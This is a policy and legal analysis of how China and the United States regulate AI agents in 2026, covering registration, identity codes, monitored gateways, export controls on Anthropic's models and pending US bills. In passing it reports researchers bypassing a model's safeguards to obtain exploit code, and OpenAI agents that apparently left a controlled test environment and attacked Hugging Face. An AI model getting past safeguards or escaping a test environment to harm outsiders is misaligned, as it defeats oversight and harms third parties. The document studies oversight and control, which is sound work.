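On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, the industry ministry, and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, issued their Implementation Opinions on agents. The Chinese text, which the newsletter Sinocism reproduces with a translation, defines agents as intelligent systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute autonomously. The definition covers both the assistant on a phone and the architecture firm's purchasing agent.

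The agencies want to divide decisions between people and agents into three levels, according to a full translation by Geopolitechs, a technology policy newsletter. Some decisions belong only to the user, some need the user's authorisation, and the agent may make the rest itself. The user keeps the right to know about the agent's own decisions and to overrule them. The Opinions don't assign particular decisions to these levels. The firm might let its agent compare monitors freely, require approval for each payment and leave building contracts to a partner.

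Supervision would depend on the sector. In sensitive fields, the CAC and the relevant regulator are to decide where companies may use agents, and to apply measures such as filing (giving a regulator details of a product), testing and product recalls "in accordance with laws". For office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely mainly on companies' own assessments, reports and platform rules. The firm's purchase of a monitor would come under this lighter supervision.

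The agencies also want to "explore" registration platforms. These would manage agents' digital identities, help agents find one another and publish what each one can do. They would also record each agent's developer, deployment method, protocols and certificates. The Opinions call for wider use of an agent interconnection protocol (AIP), a common set of rules that lets agents from different companies identify themselves and work together.

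### Why 15 July 2026 is the wrong date

The interim measures on human-like AI interaction services, which five agencies issued in April, took effect on 15 July 2026. Some commentary mistakenly treats the Opinions as enforceable from that date. The confusion may have started with the news, reported in Sing Tao Headline's *AI拟人化管理办法7.15实施 豆包及通义千问同日下线智能体功能* (2026), that ByteDance and Alibaba would both close the "agent" features of their chatbots the same day. Users had mostly made chat characters with these features, but Chinese uses the same word, *zhinengti*, for such characters and for agents that carry out tasks.

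The Opinions have no starting date or penalties. According to Geopolitechs, a CAC official who answered questions about them said that the three agencies would next improve supporting policies and set up ways to work together. Chinese agencies use documents titled "opinions" to guide officials and industry, and the Administrative Penalty Law does not let documents of this rank create penalties. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), which the government published on its English website, calls the Opinions guidelines.

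Some press reports overstate the duties. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters article in The Standard, describes the Opinions as rules that require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. The Chinese text presents this as a technology development task, in a sentence that does not name developers or anyone else as responsible for it.

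Companies still have to take the Opinions seriously, because officials will write binding rules from them. In the meantime, measures from 2022 and 2023 already require companies to file certain public-facing algorithms and generative AI services with the CAC. Sing Tao Headline reports that a campaign by Shanghai's cyberspace office had removed more than 14,000 non-compliant agents from platforms by early July.

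### Standards and device rules since May

The first results were technical standards for connecting agents, numbered GB/Z 185-2026, which China's standards authorities published in June. Science and Technology Daily's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026) counted eight documents, but the market regulator presented seven at a press conference on 26 June. The seven cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of agents, discovery, interaction and the calling of tools. GB/Z marks guidance documents, which companies do not have to follow.

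TMTPost's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, the Chinese account of the press conference, uses "closed loop" to describe the set of standards, which covers every step from identifying an agent to calling a tool. News reports made the system sound more controlling than it is. Anews' *China designing identity management system for AI agents* (2026) described a "closed-loop system" with unified identity management for all agents. The regulator did, however, name unified authentication and full traceability among its aims. At a meeting in Beijing on 21 July, officials issued the first identity codes, more than 2,000, to agents in important industries.

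A notice on devices, which the industry ministry published on 6 November 2026, comes closer to a binding duty. It covers phones, tablets, wearables and similar equipment with pre-installed agents. Manufacturers already need a network-access permit to sell such devices, and the ministry has now attached conditions about agents to the tests. According to ITHome's report of the text, the main ones are:

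- the manufacturer must test whether the agent works properly with the device, and assess the risk of fraud;
- agents on the device should carry a unique identity code, "with reference to" the national standards;
- a manufacturer that sends out an agent upgrade online must give the ministry a plan and then a report, and may offer the upgrade formally only after an expert review;
- an agent may not force its way into another company's app unless that app's developer has agreed by electronic signature.

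The GB/Z standard for identity codes is voluntary, but if the testers expect a code in that format, a manufacturer will supply one rather than risk its permit. State-linked testing bodies will also build a database of agent versions and the devices that suit them, according to Yesky's report on the ministry's explanation. The database is a modest form of registration for pre-installed agents. The notice does not cover an agent that the architecture firm installs on its own server.

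The rule on apps creates something like the agent channels that Chan and colleagues proposed. Many phone agents read the screen and tap buttons as a person would. An app's developer can now block this and admit agents only through an approved interface, where the developer can easily record what the agents do. But each developer decides whether to do this, and the notice doesn't require developers to keep records for the state.

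Other measures are less advanced. On 3 July the CAC published a draft revision of China's main rules on internet information services that would require prior approval to provide such a service. CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) quotes a law professor, Wang Limei, who counts agents among these services. If the final rules adopt her reading, companies that offer agents to the public would need a licence, but those that only use agents probably would not. The Standard reported in September that China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. The government's plan for 2026–2030 calls for standards on agents' identifiers but does not prescribe how to authenticate them, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*.

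Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, published a voluntary convention on 4 November that commits them to monitor agents in operation and cut them off when they behave abnormally (Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026)). Each company would do its own monitoring.

### The standards abroad

China offered the same standards to other countries in July 2026. It presented an English version at the World AI Conference, the Hong Kong news agency ET Net reported. Lin and Zhang (2026) report in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* that Russian and Arabic versions are to follow and that China plans to promote the standards with members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

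The proposal concerns technical compatibility and places no legal duty on foreign operators. It would influence them through trade. If Chinese shops and suppliers dealt only with agents that used the protocol, the architecture firm would have a practical reason to adopt it. Geopolitechs warns of the opposite outcome, in which China and the United States develop incompatible systems and the internet splits further.

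### Would registration and a common protocol amount to a monitored channel?

Whether China can require monitored channels for agent traffic depends partly on laws it passed long before it had a policy on agents. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months and to help the police and security services. It defines network operators broadly enough to include most companies with an office network. The Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 requires telecommunications and internet companies to help with decryption in terrorism cases. Chinese law compares as follows with the five duties that proposals for monitoring agents can involve.

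| Duty | Closest Chinese rule | Whom it binds now |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Six months of network logs | Network operators, though the logs need not show each step an agent took |
| Identification | Identity codes in the November notice | Makers of devices with pre-installed agents |
| Checkpoint run by the operator | No general rule for agents | Nobody |
| Checkpoint run by a third party or the state | International gateways | Anyone whose traffic leaves the mainland |
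| Access | Help for police and security services | Network operators, and internet companies for decryption |

Registration would extend the identification duty to more agents. A register holds facts about an agent and the company behind it, but does not record what the agent does each day. A protocol sets the format of messages but need not set their route, so two registered agents could still exchange encrypted messages directly. *AWiki* (Chang, 2026) describes a Chinese-led open protocol that has no central operator and combines agent identities with end-to-end encryption, so that only the agents exchanging a message can read it.

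The plan could still develop into a monitored channel. An agent that looks for a business partner through the registration platform reveals whom it is trying to contact, so even a simple directory could collect traffic data. Protocol designers can also build in a checkpoint. *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents register with gateways, which then connect them according to their intended tasks. The proposal comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei and is separate from the national AIP. Such a gateway would need some information about an agent's purpose, which an internet carrier does not need.

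To make the present plan a mandate, the government would have to make registration compulsory, require agents to use designated gateways and order someone to record the traffic. It has done none of this for agents in general. Registration and AIP would make a monitored channel much easier to build, but they do not amount to one. A checkpoint could recognise agents by their codes instead of guessing from their behaviour, and a standard message format would make any traffic it could read easier to sort.

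### Reasons and objections

The CAC official justified the Opinions by saying that agents' high autonomy and wide permissions create risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control (Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026)). The official also cited a target set in 2025 for agents, new smart devices and similar applications to exceed 70% adoption by 2027. Officials stress commercial reasons for the standards, saying that agents from different makers often can't work together and that shared components would cut development costs. None of these reasons requires the state to read agents' messages.

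Of the reasons for registration, traceability comes closest to monitoring, and it is a good reason. After an attack, an identity code could lead investigators to the responsible company within hours. But the operators most likely to cause deliberate harm have the least incentive to register. Chinese developers also publish many models that anyone can download and modify, so a hostile operator can build an agent without a registered supplier. A register would work better for accidents, because the operator has usually made no effort to hide.

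The privacy objection is that the code is permanent, so anyone who collected the records of the shops, clinics and banks that saw it could piece together its user's life. Any permanent agent ID has this problem. Using a separate code for each service would not prevent it if an authority could look up all of a user's codes.

The expert review in the device notice may catch a dangerous upgrade before millions of phones receive it, but it could also delay the repair of a security flaw. A fast route for urgent repairs would address this problem, but the notice's four tasks do not include one.

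### What depends on China's legal system

Other countries could copy several parts of the plan. American and European law already requires radio equipment to meet technical rules before companies may sell it, and legislatures could add an identity code to those rules. Countries don't need a particular kind of constitution to adopt voluntary standards. Some American proposals also involve registering agents.

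The gateways are much harder to copy. China could confine international traffic to a few state carriers because it did so at the start of its commercial internet, when few private networks existed. The United States and European countries have many privately owned international connections and would have to close them or put them under new controls.

The limits on the state differ even more. China's constitution protects the privacy of correspondence but lets police and prosecutors inspect it for state security or criminal investigations. Chinese police approve their own technical surveillance, while in Britain a Judicial Commissioner must approve an interception warrant. Chinese courts may decline to apply a ministry notice in a particular case if they find it unlawful, but they cannot strike down a State Council regulation as unconstitutional. An operator who objected to a compulsory agent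 gateway could lobby the ministry during a public consultation, but could not bring a challenge like those that Airbnb won in New York and Digital Rights Ireland won in Luxembourg.

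## US emergency and export-control powers, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

Existing statutes let an American president act against a technology company within hours, though he has nothing like China's gateways. The Trump administration did so in June 2026, when it placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. The controls cut off access to the models but did not require anyone to record traffic. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic made promises that involve some monitoring.

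### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block hacking requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners that defend computer systems.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world and "until further notice", according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff.

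The letter gave no reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor. It later said that every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The government does not appear to have published evidence that would settle the disagreement.

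The order concerned only foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that this permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick withdrew the controls completely on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

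Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the terms, under which Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols and releases for future models, and inform the government of any malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026).

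A company must be able to see malicious activity to report it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions that the company already required Fable customers' data to be retained for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. An agent that used Fable 5 in July was therefore sending its instructions to a company that stored customer data and had promised to tell the government about misuse. No statute required either practice, and the government obtained the promise from a company that wanted its products back on sale.

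OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, without a formal order, and limited the model to vetted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to "the government picking the customers".

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, can use such a letter to tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence, without consulting the public first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that BIS had often sent these letters to semiconductor companies about particular customers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

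The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on foreign military intelligence. That regulation applies where BIS sees an "unacceptable risk" of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence, according to the cybersecurity site HEAL Security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order also covered Canadians and every other foreign national.

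A more basic question is whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", but only if the company "releases" the technology. BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

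Commerce could reply that a user who collects enough of a model's answers can train a rival model on them, which is called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs. The deemed-export rule exempts object code even though engineers can laboriously do this. Commerce might have a stronger argument that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed for cyberattacks. But that argument would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop those answers.

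In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the House doubted existing law covered such use. He still considers the June order legally plausible, whereas the Harvard essay calls its basis "novel and uncertain". The essay has the stronger argument on remote access, because BIS would have to depart from its earlier explanation of what counts as a release.

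No court has decided the question. Legion, a California legal software company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June after losing access to the models, but it dropped the case after the controls ended (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The 2018 Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, so a future challenger would mainly have to show that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

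Export controls could affect agents even when nobody logs in to a model directly. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses to check their autonomous agents and any other system that sends prompts to a controlled model. Under Commerce's reading, the architecture firm might have enabled a deemed export if its agent used Fable 5 and a Canadian employee gave the agent instructions.

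BIS can attach conditions to a licence, so it could also turn such an order into something like a monitored-channel mandate. BIS could let Anthropic serve foreign users only if their agents connected through an interface that recorded their requests. The condition would bind only the licence holder, and it would have no basis if remote use were not an export. But if Anthropic still could not tell foreign users from American ones, it might have to record everyone's requests, just as it had to cut everyone off in June.

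Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a licensing process with proper standards. Anthropic has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent statute. The idea has reached Congress in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

### Four other powers

A president may have the power to stop a transaction or demand information about it without having the power to dictate its route. Four other sources of authority might seem to support an order on agent traffic: the Defense Production Act, section 706 of the Communications Act, a proposed rule for cloud providers, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

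| Source of power | Trigger | Reach over domestic operators | Duration | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | A need for information to carry out the Act, which concerns national defence | Any person or company | No fixed limit on a demand | Depends on periodic renewal by Congress; the order that used it for AI ended in January 2025 |
| Communications Act, section 706 | For wires, a proclaimed war or threat of war; for radio, also another national emergency | Owners of communications facilities | For wires, at most six months after the war or threat ends | In force, apparently never used on the internet |
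| Cloud customer-identification rule | An existing emergency over foreign cyberattacks | Cloud providers, which must identify foreign customers | As long as the rule and the emergency last | Proposed in January 2024, apparently never final |
| IEEPA | A declared emergency over an unusual threat that comes mainly from abroad | Only dealings in which a foreign country or national has an interest | One year, which the president can renew | In force, but does not authorise tariffs |

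#### Information under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry towards military needs. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from companies, inspect their premises and require them to keep records. Officials must first define the purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no government agency already has adequate data.

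In October 2023 President Biden used the Act to make developers of the most powerful AI models report on their training, security and safety test results. The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to collect these reports every quarter. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the proposal. Critics had argued that a law about defence production could not support general oversight of AI. The government could point out that Commerce had long used section 705 to survey industries on which the armed forces depend. No court ruled on the question.

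Section 705 could plausibly support a one-off demand that model providers report how many agents they serve and what attacks they have detected. It could also support a logging duty for agents that work for the armed forces or their suppliers. Although section 705 applies to "any person", a demand for the architecture firm's logs would be much harder to justify, because its purchase of a monitor has very little to do with national defence.

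The section contains nothing about the path traffic must take. Another part of the Act lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities. The allocation power seems a poor fit for a compulsory gateway, because it covers who gets a scarce service, not whether somebody records its use. A government lawyer might still describe the gateway as an allocation of a model provider's services.

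#### Control of wires and radio in wartime

Section 706 is the only one of the four powers that directly concerns the path that traffic takes. Once the president has proclaimed a war or threat of war, he may close any facility for wire communication or put it under a government department's "use or control". The government must pay the owner fair compensation. Congress added this power over wires in January 1942, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

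In principle, a department that took control of an internet carrier could route suspicious traffic through its own inspection equipment, but that traffic would still be encrypted. Section 706 also contains no exemption from the Wiretap Act, and the Fourth Amendment still applies in wartime.

The Communications Act defines wire communication to include services "incidental" to transmission, such as receiving and forwarding messages. The definition might cover a network that relays messages between agents, but it would be hard to argue that a language model's reply is incidental to its own transmission.

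The trigger rules out most foreseeable uses. A president could reasonably proclaim a threat of war if a hostile state's AI agents were attacking power stations, but could hardly do so because an American company had lost control of its agents during a test. For radio, any national emergency is enough. A president might argue that Wi-Fi and mobile networks count as radio stations, but an operator could avoid radio controls by using a wired connection.

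#### Identifying cloud customers

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could then have restricted or banned particular foreign customers.

This would require cloud providers to identify their customers, but not to monitor traffic. If an agent on a rented machine attacked a company, investigators could find out who had rented the machine, but the provider would not have to record what the agent did. The architecture firm would avoid even the identity check if it ran its agent on its own computer.

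The proposal still has some bearing on the June order. A provider has to ask all its customers where they are from to find the foreign ones. If Anthropic had run such checks, it might have been able to keep serving Americans. However, the checks would have had to cover individual users, because an American company's foreign employees may use its account. Critics of the proposal warned that verification would push foreign customers towards providers in other countries.

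#### Foreign transactions under IEEPA

The legal authority for the cloud proposal came from IEEPA, a 1977 law that presidents mostly use to impose sanctions. After declaring an emergency, the president may use "instructions, licenses, or otherwise" to "investigate", "regulate", "direct and compel" or "prohibit" a wide range of dealings. He may also require anyone to keep full records of those dealings and hand them over.

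These words could support a good deal of monitoring, but only where a foreign country or national has an interest in the property involved. If an American firm uses an American model to buy a computer monitor from an American shop, the statute does not apply unless there is some foreign interest, such as a foreign owner of the goods. If the agent ran on a Chinese company's servers, the president could probably ban the service or allow it only under conditions.

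IEEPA also has an exception for information and communications. The president may not regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import or export of informational materials such as publications, films and artworks, in any format. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia relied on this exception to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

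A foreign order for office equipment would not fall under the exception for personal messages, because it involves payment. An agent's correspondence with a foreign client about a design might, and the drawings it sends could count as informational materials. Legion's lawsuit raised a similar argument about Fable 5. The government could answer that recording a message, unlike the TikTok restrictions, does not stop anyone from sending it. That answer would help defend a duty to keep records, but it would be less convincing for a compulsory gateway, because the government would then forbid any message sent another way.

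In 2019 President Trump used IEEPA to declare an emergency over foreign adversaries' access to American communications technology. The Harvard essay argues that this order is a bad basis for the June controls because it targeted technology coming into the United States. The order might work better against foreign-made agents that American companies use.

### What the tariff ruling implies

IEEPA was also at issue in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 20 February. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the statute's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. President Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. The government had collected more than $200 billion in tariffs by the time of the ruling, according to The Regulatory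 Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear authorisation from Congress before it uses a statute in a way that has extraordinary economic or political importance. Courts are especially suspicious when officials claim a sweeping new power under an old law. Roberts gave weight to the fact that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in nearly half a century.

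Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts on this point. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains, Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by ordinary interpretation and saw no need for the doctrine. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters, found clear authority for the tariffs and argued that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs. Roberts's statement that emergency statutes get no exemption from the doctrine had only three votes, so it does not bind lower courts. The Regulatory Review concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". It is still the law because earlier majorities adopted it, notably in *West Virginia v. EPA*.

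A general order to route all agent traffic through monitored gateways would have several of the features that trigger the doctrine. No president appears to have used any of the four powers to control how ordinary businesses route their internet traffic in peacetime. The order would affect a very large number of companies, and their clients and correspondents would object strongly. After *Loper Bright*, courts would not defer to an agency's view that a vague statute allowed it.

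The order's opponents could also win without the doctrine. All six justices in the majority contrasted IEEPA with statutes that grant tariff powers expressly and limit them. CALEA similarly sets out carriers' interception duties expressly and limits them, so a court could reasonably doubt that IEEPA gives the president a broader power over traffic without mentioning it.

The government could reasonably reply that a routing rule is not a tax, and that the Court accepted that to "regulate" ordinarily means to control something or direct it by rule. The Court also said that IEEPA's powers include control over domestic companies engaged in foreign commerce. An order limited to agents that foreign adversaries supply or operate would therefore have a fair chance of being upheld, unless it fell within the exception for information and communications.

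The government might also argue that a president who can ban a transaction can take the milder step of allowing it only through a recorded channel. The Court rejected this kind of argument for tariffs because it considered taxing different in kind from prohibiting. A recording condition is more like the licences that IEEPA expressly mentions, so the argument would probably succeed for transactions the president could ban. It would not apply to purely domestic purchases, because IEEPA gives him no power to ban them.

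### Conditions in federal contracts

The government can require monitoring of agents that work for it without an emergency. In November 2007, the White House budget office told federal agencies to send their internet traffic through a small number of approved connections, which the Department of Homeland Security monitored with an intrusion-detection system called EINSTEIN. This was a monitored-channel mandate, but it covered only the government's own networks. The budget office relaxed it in 2019, partly because sending traffic through a few fixed points worked poorly with cloud services.

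Contracts can extend such requirements to private companies. Defence contractors already have to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. An agency could similarly require suppliers to route traffic from agents that handle its data through a gateway that records it. If the architecture firm won a contract to design a courthouse, the clause would cover its agents on that project. The firm might then put all its agents behind the gateway to avoid running two systems.

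The condition has to relate to the government's purchases. Several courts blocked President Biden's 2021 order requiring federal contractors to mandate Covid vaccinations. The Eleventh Circuit held in 2022 that he had probably exceeded his authority under the federal procurement statute, which is meant to promote economy and efficiency. A clause about agents that handle federal data would be legally much safer than one covering everything a contractor's agents do. In a 2013 case about grants to health organisations, the Supreme Court also held that the government may not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the funded programme.

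A company can normally refuse a contract whose terms it dislikes, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that refusing can have serious consequences. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted it. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

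The next month, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit reached a different result in a separate case, finding the Pentagon justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If the ruling stands, a model provider that rejects a monitoring clause might lose much more than the contract on offer.

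## American bills and state laws of 2026 on AI agents

The president's existing powers provide little basis for a general duty to send agent traffic through monitored gateways, so such a duty would need a new statute. Members of Congress proposed several bills on agents and advanced AI in the second half of 2026, but none had become law by early December. The bills would create registers, technical standards, shutdown orders and new liability. None would require every operator to use a recorded channel, although one would give agents a separate way to access the largest online platforms.

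### An entrance for consumers' agents

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. He cited the Hugging Face attack at the time, but the bill mainly concerns competition, because a shopping platform that admits only its own assistant can steer customers towards whatever earns it the most. The June draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would let customers appoint an independent "custodial user agent" to shop, post or change settings for them. Platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers would have to maintain an interface for these agents and offer it on fair terms.

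An agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. The draft also treats a user who runs an agent for itself as a provider. So if the architecture firm bought its monitor from a marketplace of that size, it might have to register before its agent could use the interface.

Each agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. The draft does not require copies to be sent to the FTC or the platform, though the FTC could seek records with its ordinary investigative powers. It also assumes that users may tell an agent to delete records. Deletion protects consumers' privacy, but an operator running its own agent could delete evidence of an attack.

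The interface resembles a checkpoint in that the platform could set security standards for agents, charge for heavy use and shut out an agent that repeatedly helped with fraud. If it refused an agent on security grounds, it would have to report the refusal to the FTC. But the draft does not require the platform to record agents' traffic, nor does it require agents to use the interface. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that control the user's own browser and act "as" the user. The architecture firm's agent could keep shopping that way unless the marketplace managed to block it.

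Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone can yet produce the records the bill needs. Software can log which tools an agent called but cannot reliably explain why. When several agents interact, investigators may also be unable to trace a bad outcome to one of them. Goodman thinks a statute could still advance the technology if the government had the capacity to support that work.

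She also worries about the FTC's independence, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may dismiss its commissioners. The worry is reasonable, since the FTC could remove a company from the register, which would cut that company's agents off from the interfaces of the largest American platforms. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic shows how a government might use such a power against a company it disliked.

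### Standards for finding agents on a network

The introduction date of the Stop Rogue AI Act is uncertain. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reported that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would introduce it on a Thursday. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) gives the date as Wednesday, 9 September. A week later, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills that their sponsors had announced but not formally introduced.

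The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, a year to publish guidance on AI agents. According to the sponsors and Axios, the guidance would help an organisation to:

- keep a continuous inventory of the agents on its systems;
- verify who built and operates each one;
- monitor agents in real time, including for data theft and for hidden instructions that hijack them;
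- keep tamper-proof logs of what they do;
- block an agent or withdraw its access at any time.

Most organisations could ignore the guidance, but federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The bill would probably require them to identify agents, keep logs and, in effect, run their own checkpoint for agent traffic, because it is hard to watch and block an agent in real time without one. Their own staff would read the logs, and the sponsors' summary does not mention sending a copy to the government.

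Under the bill, the architecture firm would have to identify its agent only if it won a federal contract. Gottheimer therefore overstates what the bill would do when he says it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", as quoted in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*.

Some of the bill's supporters have a commercial interest in it. GoDaddy registers domain names, and Infoblox sells tools for managing them. Infoblox praised the bill for favouring standards built on the domain name system, the directory that computers use to find websites. The idea still has merit, because a website could look up an agent's identity in a directory it already uses, and nobody would have to build a gateway for that purpose.

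### Orders to shut a model down

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack that many reports linked to the bill.

The bill would cover a company that runs an AI system and offers it to others, if developing the system used more than $100 million worth of computing power and the company earns at least $500 million a year from it. The Department of Homeland Security would require the company to be able to stop the model, cut off its users, suspend a risky account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The company would have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

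After an incident, the department could order the company to take any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the technical data the system records about its own operation. Officials could check compliance through audits, telemetry or visits. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

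The bill contains only one of the five duties, an access duty that would let Homeland Security read existing records. It would not require a company to create telemetry, so a model provider with poor logs could obey an order and still leave investigators with little evidence. However, the shutdown rules would put some pressure on providers to monitor their customers' agents, because a company can suspend a suspicious pattern of use only if it can detect it.

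The bill also might not cover the attack its sponsors cited, because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The government could argue that the attack was not red-teaming, since the bill's definition requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had no duty to report. Adding a sentence that defines any harm to outsiders as an incident would fix this.

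### Liability for hacking

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in early October. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to MeriTalk, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers could face civil and criminal liability if they failed to build reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

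This bill contains none of the five duties. It lets each company decide how to prevent harm, which is an advantage while nobody knows which kind of channel works best. It would also make companies pay for damage to strangers, which would give operators a reason to improve their controls, as Knight Capital's losses did for brokers.

Liability works only if the victim can find the operator and show what the agent did. A hacked company may see only an internet address, and the useful records may be on the operator's disk. An operator whose liability depends on what it knew may also prefer not to keep detailed logs. A modest logging duty would therefore make the Hawley and Murphy bill more effective.

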